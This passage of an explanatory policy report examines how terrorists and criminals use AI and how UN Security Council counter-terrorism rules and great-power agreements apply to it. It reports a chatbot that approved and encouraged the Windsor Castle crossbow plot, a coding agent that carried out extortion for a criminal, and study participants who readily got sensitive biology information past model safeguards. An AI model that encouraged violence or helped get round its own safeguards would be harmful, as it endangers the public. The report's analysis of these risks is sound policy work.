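The charge is partly true. The United States has restricted chip sales, wants allies to build on American technology and says it intends to lead. Countries that have no dispute with the United States also worry about dependence. Somalia's president warned the Council in 2025 of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister objected to how much power a few countries and private companies held over everyone else. A government whose hospitals and ministries run on a foreign company's AI has reason to ask what would happen if the company or its home state cut off the service.

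China is less persuasive when it presents itself as the injured party. Its 2017 national plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, and its armed forces want AI for the same reasons the Pentagon does. In 2025 China imposed export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It has also founded an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai, which Fu invited other countries to join. Washington can describe that as bloc-building too, although the organisation is open to more states than an alliance would be.

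The chip restrictions also show how a security dilemma works outside the arms trade. American officials presented them as a way to keep AI from strengthening a rival's army. Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold back the whole Chinese economy, which gave it a reason to spend more on its own chips. Both governments may be sincere, but each one's response confirms the other's fears.

Fu proposed more open-source AI as a remedy, meaning models that anyone may download, change and run. This would make smaller countries less dependent on American companies, and it suits China, whose developers publish many of the best open-source models. It would also make restraint harder to verify, because anyone can copy a published model.

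## How terrorists and criminals use AI

Terrorists and fraudsters can download a published AI model as easily as anyone else, and most chatbots are open to anyone with an email address. The evidence of how they use AI is strongest for propaganda and fraud, and weakest for the weapons that could kill the most people.

### Who counts as a terrorist

States have no agreed definition of terrorism. They have been negotiating a general treaty against it in the General Assembly since 2000, but they disagree on whether it should cover armed forces and people who fight a foreign occupation. The Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and to ISIL (the Islamic State group, also called Da'esh). Governments mostly decide for themselves which other people and groups to treat as terrorists.

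Council members disagreed about terrorist threats at a briefing on ISIL on 5 August 2026. The United States named drug gangs and "violent left-wing extremists" as priority threats alongside Islamist groups, according to the United Nations' *Strong International Cooperation, Concrete Action Key to Defeat Da'esh's Expansive, Adaptive Network* (2026). Russia complained of double standards and brought up the 2022 attacks on the Nord Stream gas pipelines. China and Pakistan want the Council to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have reportedly put that request on hold, citing too little evidence of links to ISIL or Al-Qaida, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026).

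If a Mexican cartel bombs a police station with a drone, the United States may count it as terrorism while another country counts it as crime. Labels also change over time. Ahmad al-Sharaa stayed on the Council's sanctions list until November 2025, when he was already president of Syria and a target of ISIL. Because countries apply the label differently, figures for "terrorist use of AI" are hard to compare between them, and a duty to keep AI away from terrorists would mean something different in each.

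Much of the evidence concerns ISIL and Al-Qaida, because Council members agree about these two networks and UN experts report on both every six months. Pakistan objects that the UN's system singles out Muslims, and says it should also cover far-right extremists. Just Security, an American online journal, criticises UN discussions for focusing on misuse by terrorists when governments also use AI in the name of counter-terrorism.

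| Misuse | Raised in the Council by | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and recruitment | UN counter-terrorism officials, Pakistan, the UAE | Good |
| Help with planning | The Secretary-General, Pakistan | A few detailed cases |
| Drones | UN counter-terrorism officials, the United States | Good for drones, thin for AI in them |
| Cyberattack and fraud | France, UN counter-terrorism officials | Good for criminals, thin for terrorists |
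| Chemical or biological weapons | The Secretary-General, France, Anthropic | No known attack; experiments with mixed results |

### Propaganda and recruitment

In 2021 two UN bodies, UNCCT and UNICRI, described terrorists as early adopters of new technology, but had no clear evidence that any group was using AI directly. The Monitoring Team, a group of experts who follow ISIL and Al-Qaida for a Council sanctions committee, has since reported such evidence. Its report, attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), said that terrorist groups had become more proficient with AI in the second half of 2025, "primarily in propaganda". They used AI translation to reach audiences in several languages quickly, and used AI tools and visual effects in their recruitment material. The team said this "did not represent a step change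 in capability".

The team relies on what governments tell it, and some governments investigate more thoroughly than others. But propaganda is meant to be seen, so outside researchers can check this finding more easily than most others.

UN officials have sounded more worried in the Council. In February 2026, Alexandre Zouev, acting head of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, brought up the use of AI in recruitment, according to Global Issues' *Intensifying ISIL threat highlights need to step up counter-terrorism measures* (2026). In August, Carmen Cantor spoke for CTED, the expert staff of the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee. She called propaganda an "operational enabler" because it also brings in money and supplies, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Briefing on the Secretary-General's report*.

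So far AI seems mainly to have increased speed and lowered costs. ISIL was already publishing polished videos and magazines in many languages in 2014, with human editors and translators. A much smaller team can now do the same work, which matters to a group that has lost most of its territory and many of its staff.

It is harder to show that AI increases recruitment. Indonesia told the Monitoring Team that extremists had recruited 110 minors through gaming platforms in 2025. The team treated this as a problem with the platforms and did not say that AI had played a part. Using a chatbot to befriend thousands of teenagers at once would be a much bigger change than better translation, but there is little public evidence that this has happened.

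### Help with planning

In July 2026 the Secretary-General reported to the Council that AI had become a recurring feature of terrorist activity. Investigators had found terrorists using it to select targets, watch for surveillance and evade the police, according to Security Council Report. These uses go beyond the propaganda that the Monitoring Team had emphasized a few months earlier, though the team had also reported that Al-Shabaab in Somalia used AI, along with encrypted messages and satellite phones, to avoid interception. Neither finding shows how much the AI helped, which could have ranged from a chatbot saying which streets have cameras to software working out a police force's patrol pattern.

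A man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had researched explosives with an AI chat program, according to a criminal complaint. The explosion killed him and injured four other people, and the FBI called it terrorism. The complaint charged Daniel Park with helping him and said that Park had shipped him about 180 pounds of a chemical used to make explosives. Park died in custody, so no jury tested these claims.

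If the complaint is right, AI probably saved the bomber some time. But the same kind of information was in print long before chatbots, and he could not have built the bomb without the chemical. Similarly, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel that January after asking ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information that was already public, along with warnings. It is impossible to tell from a chat log whether an attacker would soon have found the same information with a search engine.

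A chatbot, unlike a search engine, can also encourage an attacker. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A London court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and that it had responded approvingly to his plan and told him he could carry it out. He was mentally ill and might have made the attempt without the chatbot.

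### Drones

Of the five kinds of misuse, drone use causes the most visible harm today, but AI plays little part in most of that harm. Cantor told the Council that terrorists' use of drones had become a significant operational threat, including in parts of Africa. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that the Council also expressed concern about drone attacks in its September 2026 statement on terrorism.

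The best figures are for ISIL's affiliate in West Africa, which carried out seven drone attacks between January and October 2025, compared with one in 2024, according to the UN Security Council document. The growth is fast, but these were seven of more than 500 attacks. The group bought parts through ordinary commercial channels and assembled the drones itself. In Yemen, Al-Qaida's branch had drones with a range of 5 to 10 kilometres and was trying to make them fly further and carry more. The Monitoring Team's next report, which covers the period to June 2026, described a new "TTP Air Force" set up by the Pakistani Taliban, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

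In these accounts, groups are using more cheap drones and learning from each other how to arm them, but none of the accounts describes a drone that chooses its own targets. A group that faces no jamming has little need for such a drone, since a pilot with a video link is more accurate and costs nothing extra. The need would grow if African armies bought good jammers, as Russia and Ukraine have. The hardware would be a small obstacle, as the cheap computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone shows, but the group would still have to train and test the software or get it from someone who had. The Monitoring Team reported that governments already fear a similar transfer, of ordinary drone skills, from a separatist group in Mali to Al-Qaida's affiliate there.

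### Cyberattack and fraud

ISIL and Al-Qaida have both appealed to computer experts to join them. In August 2025 a hacker group called Cyber Jihad Movement pledged allegiance to Al-Qaida's de facto leader. The Monitoring Team thought this might increase the network's abilities. These are signs of ambition and of a shortage of skilled people. Neither network is known to have caused serious damage with a cyberattack.

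Criminals are well ahead of terrorists in using AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent to break into and extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent searched for weak points, helped decide which data to steal and drafted the ransom notes, some with demands of more than $500,000. The same report described a seller of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) who seemed unable to write the difficult parts without AI. This second case is stronger evidence that AI lowers the skill needed for cybercrime, because AI made up for a skill the seller seemed to lack, whereas in the first case it let one person do the work of a team.

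OpenAI concluded more reassuringly in October 2025 that the malicious users it had caught were mostly using AI to speed up old methods. Both companies know only about the people they catch on their own systems, and both have an interest in showing that they catch them. OpenAI's conclusion is also less convincing now, because a criminal with agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 might need far less skill than the criminals in these reports.

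Fraud depends less on technical skill than on labour. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in April 2025 that scam centres in South-East Asia, many of which hold trafficked workers, made nearly $40 billion a year in profit. It found that the operators were adopting AI to write and translate messages and to fake faces and voices. They had built the business without AI, but AI lets them approach victims in languages their workers do not speak. In January 2026 Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scam operations with links to sellers of AI tools took in about 4.5 times as much as those without such links. Larger and better-run gangs are more likely to buy these tools, so AI probably explains only part of the gap.

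Some crimes would hardly exist in their present form without AI. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that distributed AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Offenders can now produce many such images with little technical knowledge, and investigators have to work out which ones show a real child who needs help.

This evidence would matter more to the Council if its members accepted the American view that cartels and gangs are terrorists. Otherwise most of it is for the police to deal with, although the Council would find it hard to leave them to handle a ransomware attack that closed a country's hospitals during a war.

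### Chemical and biological weapons

Jack Clark of Anthropic warned the Council about biological weapons at its first meeting on AI. In September 2025 Guterres told members that AI must never make it easier to acquire or use prohibited weapons, according to a United Nations transcript. No terrorist group is known to have used AI to make a working biological or chemical weapon, so evidence about the risk comes mostly from experiments comparing people who have AI help with people who have only the internet.

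In 2024 the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without the AI models of the time. Models then improved, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI.

Two studies published in February 2026 tested what this meant for beginners. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the larger laboratory trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out molecular biology tasks. Together, the tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from scratch. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

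About 5% of the AI group completed all the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet group, a difference of one person. But the AI group did better at 16 of 17 smaller steps, and the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of uncertainty from a modest disadvantage to more than double the chance of success. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial can rule out a large effect of those models on beginners, but not a moderate one.

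The second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect. It gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and often beat experts who worked without AI. Nearly nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

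The two studies' results are compatible because a task on a computer requires only a written answer, while laboratory work also requires observation. A beginner has to notice that cells look unhealthy or that a sample has become contaminated, and may not know what to ask. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts so far to measure the risk.

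Neither study reproduced a real attack. Active Site's test was easier than reality in one respect, because it supplied a working laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find or build. It was harder in others, because participants had only eight weeks and lacked a terrorist's commitment to a cause. Both studies tested beginners. A trained biologist who has the hand skills but lacks knowledge of a neighbouring field might gain more from AI, but there are far fewer public data on such people. Above all, the laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, so its result should not be read as a finding about current models.

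The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under Bengio's chairmanship and published in February, found that AI systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions and details about dangerous pathogens. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also found that it is difficult to judge how much material obstacles still hold people back.

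Chemical weapons have had less of this kind of testing, but there is more history of terrorists using them. ISIL made and used mustard agent in Iraq and Syria a decade ago, without AI.

### Whether AI lowers the barrier to mass harm

The argument behind most of these warnings has four steps:

1. Some people want to kill on a very large scale.
2. Many of them fail, or never try, because they don't know how.
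3. AI gives them the knowledge.
4. More of them will therefore succeed.

Sceptics reply that materials, practical skill and intent are the real obstacles, and that AI supplies none of them.

The sceptics are right that few people intend to cause mass deaths, although one determined group could be enough. Al-Qaida still wants to carry out what the Monitoring Team calls "spectacular" attacks abroad. But its affiliate in Mali spent late 2025 blockading fuel deliveries to the capital and collecting ransoms. Those tactics suit a group that wants to rule territory, whereas a contagious disease would also kill its own supporters.

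Both sides of the argument about the second step can cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had trained scientists and a great deal of money. Its attempts to spread disease in the early 1990s killed nobody, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it intended. Sceptics can conclude that even well-funded experts struggle. But a knowledgeable adviser might have caught one of the sect's mistakes, which was to release a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax.

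Zhang and colleagues showed that the third step holds for written knowledge, but in mid-2025 it did not hold to any large degree for practical skill. This step is the most likely to change as models get better at explaining from a photograph why an experiment failed.

The two sides most often misunderstand each other at the fourth step. Suppose that 1,000 people want to make a biological weapon, and that each has a 10% chance of getting the knowledge, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of having the skill. If the three chances are independent, one person succeeds on average. If AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 40%, the average rises to four. AI quadruples the number of successes even though the other two obstacles are unchanged and still keep it low.

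The sceptics' best answer is that the chances are not independent. AI would give the knowledge to 300 more people, and if they are mostly careless beginners, their chance of having the skill may be 1% instead of 10%. They would then add only 0.3 successes, for a total of 1.3. All these figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on whether the people who gain most from AI could use what they learn. Trials with trained biologists would help answer that better than more trials with beginners.

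The objection hardly applies to fraud and many cyberattacks. A scammer needs no rare materials, plenty of people want the money, and AI has already lowered the skill barrier because it can do much of the skilled work. The total harm is large but spread over many victims, which is not what Council speakers usually mean by mass harm.

The sceptics' point about materials is also useful to people who accept the whole argument. Halving the chance of getting the materials would reduce the four successes in the example to two. Companies that make DNA to order can check both orders and customers, and these checks work whichever AI model the customer used, including one that can no longer be withdrawn.

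## The Council's counter-terrorism rules and how far they cover AI

Governments already have a legal duty to stop many of these misuses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council required all states to suppress terrorism, and in 2004 it required them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups. Neither resolution mentions AI, but both apply whatever tools people use. They contain almost nothing about the companies that make AI models.

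### Why the Council went further on terrorism

The Council has dealt with technology more consistently under counter-terrorism than under any other subject, according to Security Council Report. This is probably because the rules restrict people outside government. A permanent member can condemn ISIL's use of the internet without giving up any of its own cyber weapons, but a text on cyberattacks by states might limit what its agencies can do. All the members can also see themselves as victims of terrorism. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, told the Council in September 2026 that "everyone in this room" had lost soldiers in the fight against terrorism, as Mehta (2026) reported in *Together, We Hunted Down Bin Laden*.

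Terrorism was also already on the agenda, so members could add a sentence about the internet or drones without settling whether technology belongs there. Counter-terrorism work has a staff and a calendar, which the Council's AI meetings lack. All 15 members sit on the Counter-Terrorism Committee, whose expert staff, CTED, assess how each country carries out the resolutions and help arrange technical assistance. The Council must renew CTED's mandate every few years, and it added language on technology in the 2013 and 2021 renewals. The United States drafted the next renewal, in December 2025, which would extend the mandate until 5 January 2029, according to Security Council Report's *What's In Blue*.

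### The duties of 2001 and 2004

The Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks. In its binding paragraphs, the Council decided that all states shall:

- make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorism, and freeze the assets of people who commit it;
- forbid anyone on their territory to give such people funds, economic resources or financial and related services;
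- give terrorists no support, suppress their recruitment and cut off their supply of weapons;
- take "the necessary steps to prevent the commission of terrorist acts", including by warning other states;
- deny terrorists safe haven, and stop them from using the country as a base against others;
- prosecute anyone who finances, plans, prepares or commits an attack, under laws that treat this as a serious crime;
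- help other states with their investigations.

Technology appears once, in a weaker paragraph where the Council called on states to exchange information faster on several subjects, including terrorists' use of communications technology.

Resolution 1540 of 2004 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must not support private groups or individuals who try to get these weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid such people from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting or using them, or from helping or financing anyone who does. They must also control the ingredients by accounting for them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports.

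The definitions in resolution 1540 affect how far it covers AI. "Related materials", which states must control, include technology as well as physical goods, but only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. "Means of delivery" include unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A commercial crop-spraying drone is not specially designed to spread nerve agent, so a state could argue that the resolution does not require it to control sales of such drones. The state would still have to punish anyone who used one to spread the agent.

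### How technology entered the later texts

Over the next two decades, the Council gradually added provisions on technology to its counter-terrorism rules. In most of them, it expresses concern or asks states to cooperate.

| Resolution | What it added on technology | Force of the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2129 (2013) | Terrorists' growing use of information technology, above all the internet, to incite, recruit, raise money and plan | Notes the trend |
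| 2178 (2014) | Joint action to stop terrorists from using technology to incite support | Urges |
| 2341 (2017) | Cybersecurity as part of protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Calls on states to prepare |
| 2370 (2017) | Drones and their parts among the weapons that reach terrorists | Condemns the flow |
| 2396 (2017) | Biometric data to identify terrorists; digital evidence from technology companies | Binding on biometric data; encourages work with companies |
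| 2617 (2021) | "Other emerging technologies", and the growing misuse of drones worldwide | Expresses concern |
| 2663 (2022) | The danger that private groups will exploit scientific advances to get weapons of mass destruction | Expresses concern |

Some of these additions have more force than their verbs suggest, because they help governments interpret the duty, in place since 2001, to cut off the supply of weapons to terrorists. Now that the Council has listed drones and their components among those weapons, a government can hardly argue that the duty doesn't cover a shipment of armed drones.

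"Calls on" is the most ambiguous verb. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice treated a paragraph in which the Council "calls upon" states to do something as binding because of its context and purpose. Lawyers therefore look at the whole text and at what members said when they adopted it. By that test, the 2017 cybersecurity paragraph is most likely a strong request. It concerns plans and preparations that vary from country to country. The Council also asked the Counter-Terrorism Committee to look for good practices and gaps, which it would be unlikely to do if it were enforcing a fixed rule.

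The one clearly binding addition concerns governments' own use of technology. Resolution 2396 requires states to build systems to collect biometric data so that they can identify terrorists, and it lists facial recognition, which in its modern form is a type of AI, among the kinds of data they could use. The Council has come closer to requiring governments to use AI against suspected terrorists than to requiring them to keep it from terrorists.

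### The committee's guidance

Since 2021 the Council has left most of the work on new technology to the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which has produced non-binding guidance. Under India's chairmanship, the committee met in Mumbai and New Delhi on 28 and 29 October 2022 and adopted the Delhi Declaration. Its members expressed concern about terrorists' use of the internet, social media and drones, and announced plans to write non-binding principles on drones, new ways of moving money, and information and communications technology. They did not plan a separate set of principles for AI at the meeting, which ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

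The committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on drones in December 2023. TRENDS MENA called them the first UN document of their kind. They advise governments to include drones in their counter-terrorism strategies and laws, learn the risks, develop ways to detect and respond to hostile drones, and share information. CTED still works with governments to keep drones from armed groups, according to the UN summary of a Council briefing in August 2026.

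The Algeria Guiding Principles of January 2025 cover virtual currencies, online payment systems and digital fundraising. They recommend that governments take a risk-based approach and concentrate on the services terrorists are most likely to abuse, because most people use online payment systems for ordinary purposes such as shopping or sending money home.

By March 2026, the committee had still not adopted the principles on information and communications technology that it had promised more than three years earlier, and no adoption has been reported since. Security Council Report suggests this is because the subject is politically sensitive and the committee has less existing work to build on. For drones, it could draw on the work of the UN's civil aviation agency, and for finance, on the work of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. No comparable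 body has set widely accepted standards for what people may say or find online.

The missing guidance would have been the most useful for AI, since chatbots and machine-made propaganda reach people mainly through the internet. CTED does track generative AI, deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and the algorithms that spread violent material, as well as gaming platforms, 3D printing and self-driving cars. In November 2025, CTED and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional body, published a report on critical infrastructure. They found that AI can help power station operators predict faults and respond to emergencies, but may also give attackers new ways to cause damage. Many governments had begun to pass laws on this, while others lacked the capacity or found such laws hard to write.

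### The statement of 11 September 2026

The Council adopted a presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September 2026, at a meeting that France called for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. According to Xinhua, members expressed deep concern over the growing use of new technologies for terrorist purposes, and particular concern over terrorists' use of the internet. They also recognised that technical innovations may offer significant opportunities to fight terrorism. They were concerned that terrorists increasingly use drones to attack or enter critical infrastructure and public places, and to traffic drugs and arms. They stressed that states need to cooperate against these threats.

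Little of that was new. The Delhi Declaration had already described trafficking by drone and drone attacks on infrastructure and public places, and resolution 2617 contained similar language. The statement mainly repeated wording from the committee's guidance at the level of the Council, and it imposed no new duties.

News reports leave it unclear whether the Council named AI. Xinhua's account of the presidential statement does not mention it. Prokerala's wire story *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a call for a system to counter "terrorist use of new technologies, drones, satellites, social media, artificial intelligence", but attributes it to a press statement, which is less formal than a presidential statement. The quoted words are also blunter than fifteen governments usually agree on, and may come from a summary of the meeting, so they are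 not reliable evidence of the presidential statement's wording.

The Council had adopted at least two other presidential statements on terrorism in the previous five years, although several outlets, including Global Issues, called this one the first in that time. It adopted one on 15 December 2022 under India's presidency, according to ThePrint's *Under India's presidency, UNSC adopts statement underscoring obligation of nations*. In that statement, members condemned the flow of drones and drone parts to ISIL and Al-Qaida, as Editorji's *India at helm, UN Security Council adopts statement* reported. The Council adopted another in January 2025, which Algeria had proposed in connection with a debate on terrorism in Africa, and the UN (2025) recorded that decision as unanimous. The outlets may have meant the first anniversary statement in five years, since the Council issued one in January 2021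 to mark twenty years of resolution 1373.

The reports of tense negotiations do not identify which groups, or which words on technology, members argued over. One of the groups may have been the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group that China's envoy, Sun Lei, raised in his speech that day. He complained of double standards and asked the authorities in Syria and Afghanistan to fight the group, according to Xinhua's *China calls for solidarity, cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026). The group is on the Council's sanctions list, but the United States removed it from one of its own terrorism lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that it still existed. Sun also called for faster international work on rules for emerging technologies and greater use of them for early warning and monitoring.

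### A downloaded model and a planned attack

Suppose a company in country A publishes an AI model that anyone can download. A group in country B runs it on a laptop to choose a power station to attack in country C, plan a route for an explosive drone and write messages to recruits. All three governments already have duties under the Council's counter-terrorism rules.

| Government | What it must do | What the Council only asks of it |
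|---|---|---|
| B, where the group is | Prosecute the planning as a serious crime, freeze the group's money, suppress its recruitment and stop it from attacking C | Cooperate against online incitement |
| C, where the target is | Take the necessary steps to prevent the attack and help B's investigation | Protect the power station, including its computers |
| A, where the developer is | Help the investigators and prosecute anyone who knowingly helped the group | Work with technology companies on digital evidence |

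Country B does not need a law on AI to meet its duties. If its law makes it a crime to prepare a terrorist attack, that law also covers a plan drafted by software. The police would need to show what the group meant to do, and the questions its members typed into the model could be good evidence of that.

Country A could do much less to help than the table suggests. The group ran the model on its own laptop, so the company has no record of the conversation and no account to close. If the group had used a chatbot on the company's servers, investigators could have asked for the messages, and the same duty to assist would have been far more useful.

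If A's government knows about the plot, it must warn C. But if an employee of a chatbot company notices somebody planning an attack, nothing in resolution 1373 specifically requires the company to tell the police, so the government may never get the information it would have to pass on. Some countries have their own reporting rules, but the Council has not set a common one.

### What the rules leave out about developers

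The Council has not told governments to make AI developers test models for terrorist uses before release, build in safeguards, report misuse, or consider the risks before publishing a model that they cannot later withdraw.

One could argue that the phrase "necessary steps to prevent" in resolution 1373 creates such duties. If a government knows that a model gives competent help with bombings and lets a company publish it anyway, it has arguably not taken every necessary step. But the phrase leaves each government to decide what is necessary, and it would be too broad if it covered every useful tool. Terrorists also use phones, maps and rented vans, and nobody reads the resolution as a duty to license map-makers. The argument is stronger for products that help attackers a great deal and other people very little. General-purpose AI models don't fit that description, since nearly all their users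 are doing something harmless.

The ban on giving terrorists resources comes closer to covering developers. The Council's sanctions resolutions on ISIL and Al-Qaida confirm that the asset freeze extends to resources used for internet hosting and related services. A company that knowingly ran a model on its servers for a listed group would very probably break the national laws implementing those sanctions. Those laws are much harder to apply to a company that put a model file online for anyone to download and never dealt with the group.

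Resolution 1540 looks more promising for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because the materials that states must control include technology. But exemptions in the control lists limit its reach. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological goods, exempts information in the public domain. That exemption would probably cover a model that anyone may download, however dangerous the information it could provide. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most powerful AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model) to its export controls. It exempted models that developers had already published, and in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

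A popular proposal to make states criminalise the use of AI to develop biological weapons would mostly repeat Resolution 1540, which already requires them to forbid private persons to develop such weapons by any means. The new duty might help in countries that never passed proper laws under the 2004 resolution. A new resolution of the kind Morocco has suggested would add more if it covered earlier stages, for example by requiring governments to have dangerous models tested or to make DNA suppliers check their customers.

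So far the Council has preferred to ask companies for help. In 2017 it encouraged governments to work with them on evidence, and in the same year CTED and a Swiss organisation, ICT4Peace, launched Tech Against Terrorism, which promotes voluntary good practice among technology companies. According to a United Nations transcript of the August 2026 briefing on ISIL, one UN official told members that the group's use of AI, drones and encrypted messages showed a need for stronger "governance, oversight, and international cooperation, including with the private sector". The resolutions do not yet provide this. Voluntary work suits companies that want to keep terrorists off their services, but it has little effect on a developer that ignores requests.

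### Whether vague rules license censorship

Human rights lawyers have objected to resolution 1373 from the beginning because the Council obliged states to punish terrorism without defining it. A government can therefore call its critics terrorists and claim that the UN requires their arrest. The resolution mentions human rights only in a paragraph about refugees. In 2005 the Council also called on states to prohibit incitement to terrorism. Because incitement consists of words, a government can stretch its definition more easily than that of a physical act such as bombing.

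Some governments have used terrorism laws or designations against journalists and companies. In 2012 an Ethiopian court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison under a broad anti-terrorism law, after he wrote about the Arab uprisings and criticised the use of that law against journalists. In October 2022 Russia's financial monitoring agency put Meta, Facebook's owner, on its list of terrorists and extremists. Neither government needed the Council's permission, and both might have done the same without resolution 1373. But these cases show what could happen if the Council told every state to keep AI away from terrorists and let each state define who they are. A government could order a developer to make its chatbot refuse questions about an opposition party, or to hand over the names of people who asked them.

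Defenders of the rules point out that the Council has since narrowed them. Resolution 1566 of 2004 described terrorist acts as crimes committed with intent to kill, seriously injure or take hostages, in order to terrorise the public or coerce a government. The acts must also be offences under existing anti-terrorism treaties. The Council's later texts on incitement and on technology require or ask states to respect human rights. There is also a practical argument for restraint. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker told the General Assembly in 2026 that terrorists exploit "heavy-handed responses that alienate the very communities whose trust is essential". On this view, a government that censors widely makes policing harder for itself.

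The defenders are right about the texts, but resolution 1566's description of terrorism does not oblige states to change their laws, and many have kept broader definitions. Enforcement is also weak. CTED considers human rights when it assesses a country, but it normally publishes the result only if the government agrees, and the Council does not penalise states for excessive counter-terrorism measures.

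The objection is strongest against rules on content, which the missing third set of principles would largely cover, and much weaker against rules on freezing money or securing nerve agents. If the Council ever placed a duty on AI developers through their governments, it could reduce the risk of abuse by naming the conduct it wants to prevent. A rule against helping people produce any pathogen on a fixed list would be much harder to use against a newspaper than a rule against "terrorist content".

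## What the major powers have agreed with one another

The United States, China and Russia can each veto a binding Security Council rule on AI, so their agreements with one another are a fair guide to what the Council could do. So far they have mostly agreed to talk. No two of them have a treaty with each other on AI, and the clearest written agreement between any two on military AI is a sentence about nuclear weapons from November 2024.

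### Five levels of agreement

Governments use the word "agreement" for anything from a plan to meet again to a treaty with inspectors. It helps to separate five levels:

1. Talks, in which governments agree to meet or to keep a line open but promise no change in what they do.
2. A shared principle, in which they state the same view of what ought to happen.
3. A political commitment, in which a government promises particular actions but would break no law by going back on them.
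4. A legal duty, under a treaty or a binding Council resolution.
5. A verifiable duty, which is a legal duty that other states can check.

Suppose two presidents discuss human control of nuclear weapons. If they only arrange another meeting, they have agreed to talks. If both say that humans should control these weapons, they share a principle. If each promises to keep a named officer at every step of a launch, they have made a political commitment. A treaty with the same words would create a legal duty, which would be verifiable only if each side could check whether the other's officers were there.

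The scale measures how firmly governments have committed themselves, not how much good an agreement does. A phone line that prevented one war would do more good than a treaty that everybody ignored.

| Agreement | Level | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Shared principle | Joined | Joined | Not involved |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Talks | Joined | Joined | Not involved |
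| Understanding on military AI, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Shared principle at most | Announced it | Did not record it | Not involved |
| Three-power declaration, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Talks on nuclear risks, nothing on AI | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Political commitment | Launched it | Did not join | Did not join |
| Military AI summit, The Hague, 2023 | Shared principle | Joined | Joined | Not invited |
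| Military AI summit, Seoul, 2024 | Shared principle | Joined | Did not join | Did not join |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña, 2026 | Shared principle | Did not join | Did not join | Did not join |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Talks | Voted against the panel's members | Voted for them | Voted for them |

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official account included the same point. GZERO Media described the agreement as the first of its kind between the two countries, and noted that China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months.

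According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI. He called the principle "a good place to start". Neither president wanted to give AI that control, which is probably why they could agree to rule it out.

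The sentence states a shared principle, since "affirmed the need" does not promise any action. The presidents did not define control or mention the software that warns of an attack or advises a leader. Biden left office two months later, and his successor could change the policy without breaking any law. But a government that automated its launch decision would contradict its own published statement, which has some value in a field where most plans are secret.

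Russia has made no comparable public pledge with either country. A year later, Russia and the United States both voted against the General Assembly's resolution on human control of nuclear command.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

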